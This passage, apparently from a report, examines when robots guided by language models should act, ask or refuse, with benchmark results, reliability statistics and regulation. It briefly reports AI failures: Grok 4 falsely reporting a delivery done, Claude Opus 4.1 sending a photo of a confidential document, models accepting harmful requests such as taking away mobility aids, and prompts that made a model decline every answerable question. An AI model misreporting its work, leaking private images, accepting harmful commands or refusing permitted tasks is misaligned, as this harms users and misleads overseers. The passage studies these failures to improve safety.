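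KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both settings and asked for help less often than the simpler method. In the kitchen, though, the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of step but not whether the arm can carry it out.

The robots asked for help very often. The researchers made many of the requests ambiguous on purpose, so robots should need to ask less often in an ordinary household. Even so, the kitchen robot's first choice was right in about 62 percent of tasks and it asked for help in 67 percent, so in at least 29 percent of tasks it asked when its first choice was correct. Some of those questions were reasonable, because a first choice counted as correct even if it was a lucky guess.

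### Two ways to be wrong about refusing

A robot can act when it should refuse, or refuse when it could act, so a test has to measure both errors.

Wu and colleagues built such a test for *embodied question answering*, in which a system answers questions about rooms it has seen or can explore. They paired 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that lacked necessary information, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a room with several white cabinets. People declined to answer 91 percent of the unanswerable questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined about 43 percent, and only 4 percent of those that could refer to several objects.

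The table gives both error rates as percentages. The rates in the last column follow from the recall and accuracy that Wu and colleagues report, since half the questions are answerable. Gemini's rates come from a separate comparison in the same study, so they differ slightly from the overall figure.

| System | Answered when it should have declined | Declined when it could have answered |
|---|---|---|
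| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, with reasoning | 78.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, general prompt to abstain | 24.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detailed prompt to abstain | 38.1 | 41.2 |

The prompts made the 7-billion-parameter model more cautious, but no better at recognising which questions to decline. Its two error rates added up to about 80 percent with or without a prompt, compared with 100 percent for tossing a coin. The detailed prompt eliminated almost all wrong attempts by another system, which explored the rooms before answering, but also made it decline every answerable question.

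Training on examples gave much better results, but the 7B model had learned to recognise the wording of unanswerable questions, such as those that begin with "who". It wrongly answered 17 percent of the unanswerable questions and wrongly declined 10 percent of the answerable ones, and these rates barely changed when the researchers replaced the images with random ones. A designer can detect this reliance on wording by asking the same question in two rooms, one where the robot can answer it and one where it cannot.

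These results affect how to interpret the prompt that raised the abstention rate of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to 90.8 percent and that of GPT-5.4 Mini from 15.4 to 88.3 percent. Every instruction in that test called for abstention, so Yeke and colleagues could not measure how many possible tasks the prompted models would refuse. They also graded asking a question, proposing to look first and refusing outright as the same response. A planner that asked the user where to find an object, without looking, would get full marks. The prompt is still worth trying because it is easy to add, but the designer needs to test it on possible tasks too.

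### Models that only move

It is harder to get a refusal from a VLA, whose usual output is a movement. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) took simulated tasks that eight VLAs could usually do and made their instructions impossible to carry out. The 1,413 altered instructions included some that named an absent object and some that contradicted themselves. The VLAs still completed the original task in 22.5 to 77.2 percent of runs, so a robot told to move an object that isn't there may move the usual one instead.

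The remaining runs may include failed attempts as well as refusals. A model called $\pi_0$-FAST failed half of the altered tasks whose original versions it could do. When it failed, its gripper still made, on average, 74 percent of its usual approach towards the object. Counting every unfinished task as a refusal would overestimate how cautious the robot was.

Telling the VLAs to check the instruction first did not reliably help. For OpenVLA, it lowered completion of the original task by 5 percentage points when the instruction was invalid, but by 20 points when it was valid. For $\pi_0$-FAST, the reductions were 21 and 39 points. Hou and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hsieh and colleagues that trains a VLA to detect false premises and respond in words before it moves. Without such training, the planner should decide whether to refuse an instruction before passing it to the VLA.

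### How long to look

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the mug is in the kitchen, and a quick look would find it 80 percent of the time if it were there. After one failed look, the chance that the mug is in the kitchen is still

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1} \approx 0.64 .$$

The chance that the mug is there falls to 26 percent after a second failed look and about 7 percent after a third. A robot that declines after one failed look would usually be wrong. The calculation assumes that the looks are independent, so the robot has to move between them, because a mug behind the kettle will stay hidden from the same spot.

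In *VLN-NF*, a robot in a simulated building has to go to a named room, search it for an object, and report whether the object is there. Half of the instructions name an absent object. The most accurate system, which used GPT-4o to guide the search, entered the right room and gave the right answer in 41 percent of episodes. Once it was in the right room, its answer was right about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A version with the older GPT-3.5 travelled less than half as far inside the room and gave the right answer in 38 percent of episodes, so more searching may help only a little.

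The benchmark's audit of wrong "not found" reports suggests that the robot should confirm it is in the right room before declining. In 56 percent of these reports, it had failed to reach the right room. Another 31 percent came from uncertainty in recognising the object, and the rest from poor control of the search. When the robot does decline, it should tell the user where it looked. If it says it checked the counter and the table, the user can suggest the dishwasher.

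### The cost of too many questions

Questions take the user's time, and a user who hears too many may stop paying attention. Inattention would weaken KnowNo's guarantee, which assumes the user answers correctly. If a robot asks in 67 percent of tasks and the user gets 5 percent of the answers wrong, the failure rate rises by about 3 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues note that two earlier methods for teaching robots to ask questions led them to ask too many. One remedy is to ask only when the answer would change what the robot does. If two clean, identical mugs are on the counter, for example, the robot can bring either without asking. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) finds that the questions people ask depend more on what the task requires than on whether the wording is ambiguous.

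The question should also be easy to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, argue that hard questions lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and then to more questions. Their system takes into account both how well a question would separate the candidates and how easily a person could answer it. "The blue one or the white one?" is better than asking which mug is 12 cm from the sink, even if either answer would identify the mug. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has a language model write one short question that names the available options.

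Designers should also choose carefully which measure of help to reduce. Under ideal conditions, KnowNo minimises the average number of options left, not the number of questions the robot asks. A robot that always has two options left asks every time, while a robot that has one option left half the time and three the other half has the same average but asks half as often. Ren and colleagues suggest minimising the number of questions directly in future work.

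### Matching the allowance to the harm

Let $c$ be the probability that the robot's preferred action is right, $H$ the cost of a wrong action and $q$ the cost of a question. If the user will answer correctly, asking is better when

$$(1-c)\,H > q, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c < 1 - \frac{q}{H}.$$

Kalai and colleagues' threshold for abstaining comes from the same kind of comparison. If the penalty is 1 for asking a question and 5 for bringing the wrong mug, the robot should ask whenever its confidence is below 80 percent. If the penalty for bringing the wrong medicine is 1,000, it should ask whenever its confidence is below 99.9 percent.

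This rule needs calibrated confidence. With conformal prediction, the designer can instead set a smaller error allowance for more harmful mistakes. The table reuses the four options from the mug example, at 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and adds two made-up cut-offs from the same 99 cases.

| Allowance | Score used | Cut-off | Probability needed | Options left | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80th | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | Act |
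| 10% | 90th | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 | Ask |
| 1% | 99th | 0.97 | 0.03 | 4 | Ask |

The designer needs a separate set of calibration cases for each level of harm. Otherwise, a robot could meet a 10 percent error allowance overall by being almost perfect with towels and often wrong with knives. The software has to assign each request to a level before anyone knows the correct option, using only the request, the scene and the list of options. A cautious rule is to use the strictest level if any option involves heat, a blade or medicine.

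An allowance of $\epsilon$ requires at least $1/\epsilon - 1$ cases, so an allowance of 0.1 percent requires 999. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so every option stays and the robot always asks. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 multi-step cases, so at that rate 999 would take about ten hours for each level of harm. For an action such as handing someone medicine, it is simpler to require the user's confirmation every time.

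## Deciding whether a system is reliable enough to use

An error allowance helps only if someone has measured how often the whole system goes wrong. Few researchers have measured this with a recent language model and a real robot, and their results vary widely from task to task.

### Language models in control of a robot

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs (2025) had language models steer a small wheeled robot around an office to deliver butter. The robot had cameras, a laser scanner and a tray but no arms, so it needed no vision-language-action (VLA) model, and the test measured only the language model's planning. At each step, the model received photographs and a map and chose one command, such as driving to a point or messaging someone.

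Each model attempted six tasks five times each. For comparison, three people steered the same robot using a web page, without knowing the tasks or the office in advance. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for the three best models and for people.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
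| Work out which package contains butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has left the desk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| Plan a route in stages of up to 4 metres | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 95 |

None of the six models ever detected that the user had moved from the place marked on the map. In the waiting task, Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter. Six seconds later it left for its charger, before anyone had confirmed taking the butter. This hallucination resembles the error a vision-language-action model (VLA) makes when it continues after a missed grasp.

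Some of the scores are misleading. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Opus 4.1's 60 percent in route planning to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot sometimes drifted around the corner. The scoring also counted some cautious behavior as failure. In one run, Opus 4.1 picked out the right bag as the likely one, got lost while trying to get a closer look, and stopped without answering. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 produced so many questions that it failed three of its five full deliveries.

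That model averaged 27 percent, below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers conclude that training for robotics did not help. The evidence is thin, since the model had 8 successes out of 30, compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models are now about a year old, and Andon Labs does not appear to have published a newer edition. It has updated a different test, in which models draw floor plans. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* reports that people score only about 0.59 on that test, where a perfect plan scores 1, so a model's score on such a test means little without the human score for comparison.

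### Tests of physical safety

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks use text, images and video, instead of a robot, to test whether models recognise physical danger. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the company reported that its models did well on the first version and described this as an initial assurance. Within months, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) presented a harder version in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, with scenarios based on American hospital injury reports and common robot limits, such as how much an arm can lift.

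| Test | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 319 scenarios | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | The same scenarios | 74% correct for the top models |
| Recognise the risk in a video | 287 videos | 27 points lower than in text for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 points lower for GPT-5 |
| Point only to objects that the robot's limits allow | 164 images | Violations in 38.6 to 75% of cases |

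Five people labelled each written scenario and video, and the researchers kept those on which the labellers largely agreed. Those labels are used as the correct answers, so there is no separate human score.

The last row matters most for a planner. In one example, the model is told that the robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and has to point to the objects the robot can lift. It only needs to apply the given rule to what it sees. The rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary room, because every image contained at least one forbidden object. As with CHAIR scores, a model can also get a good rate by declining everything.

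More reasoning generally reduced errors here, especially in smaller models, unlike on the impossible tasks in *HEAL*. Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model on just 200 examples in which the reasoning checked each object against the rule. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of any model and pointed about as accurately as before.

Google DeepMind released its newest robot models on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planner refuses unsafe commands to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for help when uncertain. Planners lacked these abilities in the tests of impossible instructions.

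*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) calls the new planner the company's safest model and reports that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near. It also reports that the planner found the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 30 ml per second, stopping 0.96 seconds late pours about 29 ml too much. That is acceptable in a large mug with room to spare, but it would make a mug that is already full to the brim overflow.

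These are the developer's own evaluations and should be read with its caveats. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature that stops a robot when people approach as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a buyer should not count it as an emergency stop. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, says that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

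Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) set a much stricter standard in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They gave language models written requests of the kind a robot might receive, some harmful and some impossible. They counted a model as unsafe if it accepted even one harmful request, or rated even one harmful or impossible request as feasible. Every model failed, and some accepted requests to take away people's mobility aids.

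The researchers compare this rule to grounding an aircraft when a critical part fails in an early test. The rule is good for finding hazards, but it can't rank models or estimate how often they accept harmful requests, because a model that accepts one in 10,000 fails just like one that accepts half. The study involved no moving robots, and its discrimination tests used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which are now old. Those tests did find a harm that a list of physical injuries would miss: GPT-3.5 always preferred to ask a non-disabled person to cook dinner, whatever the other person's disability was.

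### Accidents and their causes

Sharrock and colleagues describe accidents in which a robot controlled by a language model drove down stairs, and they were able to examine the causes. At first, the model planned as if the robot could manage stairs. It began avoiding them once the researchers told it that the robot had wheels, so a false assumption about the robot's body explains those accidents. Knowing about the wheels would not have prevented the others, in which the model could not tell stairs from a ramp, drove the robot closer to take a photograph, and sent it over the edge because it controlled the robot's movements poorly.

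Most public reports contain too little detail for this kind of analysis. A video from June 2025 shows a humanoid robot at a public demonstration kicking a small child, who fell. Philenews' *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλωτσάει κατά λάθος μικρό παιδί (βίντεο)* reports that dozens of children were standing nearby, but it gives no technical cause, and the robot may not have used a language model. Whatever the cause, keeping the children further away would have prevented the injury.

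Industrial robots that used no language model have killed people. *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, in The Machine Record, describes a 2018 case in which a worker adjusted a sensor, had the machines restarted so he could watch them, and entered the area while they were repeating their cycle.

For 2026, there seems to be no public report that clearly traces a physical injury to a language model's false belief about its surroundings. This is weak evidence of safety, because few robots that use language models work among the public so far, and news reports rarely include the records that would reveal the cause of an injury.

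### Listing the harms and limiting the model's authority

A decision about whether to use a particular robot should start with the harms it could cause, including harms other than injury. Sharrock and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to report what it saw at an empty desk, and it sent a photograph of a laptop displaying a confidential document. The buyer then decides how often each harm would be tolerable across all the robots that will run the system. The rates below are made up, but the method of working them out is general.

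| Harm | Tolerable frequency | As a rate | Failure-free trials needed | The model may |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the wrong mug | One mug in 20 | 5% | 60 | Act alone |
| Breaks a glass | Once a month, at 10 glasses a day | 1 in 300 | 900 | Act after a feasibility check |
| Sends a private photograph | Once in ten years, at 5 photographs a day | 1 in 18,250 | About 55,000 | Only propose |
| Scalds someone | Once a year among 1,000 robots, at 2 hot drinks a day each | 1 in 730,000 | About 2.2 million | Only propose, or not carry hot drinks |

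"Only propose" means that the model can suggest the step, but the robot cannot carry it out until a person, or software with its own source of information, approves. How much the model is allowed to do depends largely on the fourth column. Having a kitchen robot carry hot drinks 2.2 million times as a test is impractical, so protection against scalding has to come from something that can be shown to be reliable in another way, such as a lidded cup.

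### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a robot's true failure rate is $p$ and its trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 300 runs without a failure, the limit is 1 percent. A robot that does 50 tasks a day and fails at 1 percent of them will fail once every two days on average.

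| Claim | Clean runs needed | Runs needed if one fails | Failures a year at that rate, 50 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 | About 47 | 1,825 |
| Below 1% | 300 | About 475 | 183 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | About 4,750 | 18 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | About 47,500 | 2 |

Small tests support only weak claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the packages in all five of its attempts in Butter-Bench, but five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. (The shortcut $3/n$ gives 60 percent, because it is inaccurate for so few runs.)

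To have a good chance of passing, a robot also needs a true failure rate well below the claimed one. If its true rate is 0.5 percent, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. At 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent. The tester should therefore choose the number of runs and the number of permitted failures before starting. Adding runs after a disappointing result until the figures look better invalidates the limit. If a developer repairs the software after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

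### Why one kitchen says little about another

The calculation assumes that each run is an independent random sample of the situations the robot will face. Three hundred runs in one kitchen don't meet that assumption, because they share the same lighting, cupboards and floor. Suppose one kitchen in ten has glass cupboard doors, and the robot fails 20 percent of its tasks there but none anywhere else. The average failure rate across homes is 2 percent, but a tester who picks one kitchen at random has at least a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures, however many runs the robot does.

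A rough formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent runs that a clustered test is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the total number of runs, $m$ is the number per kitchen, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same kitchen. With $\rho$ at 0.1, 300 runs in one kitchen are worth about 10 independent ones. Ten runs in each of 30 kitchens are worth about 158. A test in a single kitchen can't even reveal what $\rho$ is.

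For faults that depend on the building, reliability tests therefore need to cover many kitchens. If ten kitchens reveal no problem, up to 26 percent of all kitchens could still have one. Bringing that limit below 5 percent takes 59 kitchens with no problem in any of them. A buyer with only one kitchen has an easier task, because it is enough to test the system there, as long as the runs cover different times of day, users and states of untidiness.

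Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its Gemini Robotics On-Device model, which it says has a limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those it was trained on.

### Monitoring after the start

Testing continues once the robot is in use. At first, a person can approve each of the model's plans before the robot carries it out, which produces test cases from real requests at little risk. The robot should store the camera images, the scene description, the instruction, the plan, the result of every check and the motor commands. With these records, an engineer can tell whether an accident began with a missed object, a false statement in the model's output or a slipping wheel.

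The operator also needs a rule for when to stop using the robot. A robot that does 50 tasks a day and fails at 1 percent of them should average about 3.5 failures a week. If that rate hasn't changed, eight or more failures in a week would happen less than 3 percent of the time, so eight failures are a good reason to take the robot out of use and look for what changed, such as a software update or a dirty camera.

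A limit on retries is also useful. During early work on Butter-Bench, a charging dock broke and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept trying to use it. The model wrote pages of increasingly incoherent text, including a claim that the system had achieved consciousness. The researchers could not reproduce this in newer models. A rule to call a person after the third failed attempt would have ended the episode much sooner.

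### What the law and the standards ask

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess machinery in which a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, which gives manufacturers a reason not to use a language model for safety functions. If the model only chooses tasks and a conventional system detects people and stops the robot arm, this rule may not require an independent assessment, but the manufacturer must still assess the risks of the whole machine.

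The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, so it is more likely to apply to a robot. Lawmakers negotiating the Omnibus disputed how the Act should overlap with machinery law, so the final text is a safer guide for manufacturers than older summaries.

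International standards are more specific about engineering. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. ISO has also been developing ISO 25785-1 for robots that have to balance actively, as most humanoids do. These robots need separate rules because cutting the power, the usual way to make a machine safe, can make a humanoid fall on someone. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the use of key safety standards in research lags behind the technology.

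Jindal and colleagues name two standards that AI systems would eventually have to meet, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1. Both grade a safety function, such as an emergency stop, by its reliability. Performance Level d in ISO 13849-1, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this through trials alone would take 3 million hours without such a failure by the $3/n$ rule, or about 342 years of continuous running.

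Engineers make hardware reliable enough by combining parts with known failure rates and adding backups. This doesn't work for a language model, whose errors come from particular inputs rather than wear. Azeem and colleagues cite the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who similarly criticizes applying hardware methods to complex AI systems. The emergency stop should therefore not depend on the language model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes such an arrangement, in which separate low-level systems handle tasks such as avoiding collisions.

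### Starting now or waiting

One argument for early use is that designers can remove many hazards in advance when the task is narrow. In Butter-Bench, three models found the packages in all 15 of their combined runs, and a single sentence about wheels was enough to make a model start avoiding stairs. Khlaaf recommends assessing safety within a defined set of operating conditions, and Azeem and colleagues accept that this may be appropriate where nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe. An engineer can describe and test such conditions, for example carrying towels on one floor with a gate at the stairs and a person in the room. Early use also provides data that a laboratory cannot. Sharrock and colleagues suggest putting robots in homes and offices, with safeguards, as one way to collect examples of social behaviour.

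The evidence for reliability on narrow tasks is still limited, since 15 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 18 percent. That rate would be unacceptable for a task involving knives, though only a nuisance for one involving towels.

One argument for waiting is that the sentence about wheels came after the robot had gone down the stairs. Sharrock and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every such constraint for a more complex robot. Listing them may not be enough either, because in the ASIMOV test the best of the major models broke a rule stated in its instructions in more than a third of the images. Newer models probably do better, but the published claims come mainly from their developer. Hardware is another obstacle. In The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, calls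 true dexterity a distant goal. The article also describes the machines as far from ready for the home.

Much of this disagreement is about how varied the robot's work is. A buyer can try to list everything the robot may touch, everywhere it may go and what could go wrong there. If the robot only handles towels on one floor, the list is short enough to test every item, and there is a good case for starting under supervision. Waiting is easier to justify than a supervised start if the robot has to do whatever anyone in the house asks, because the buyer could never complete the list.
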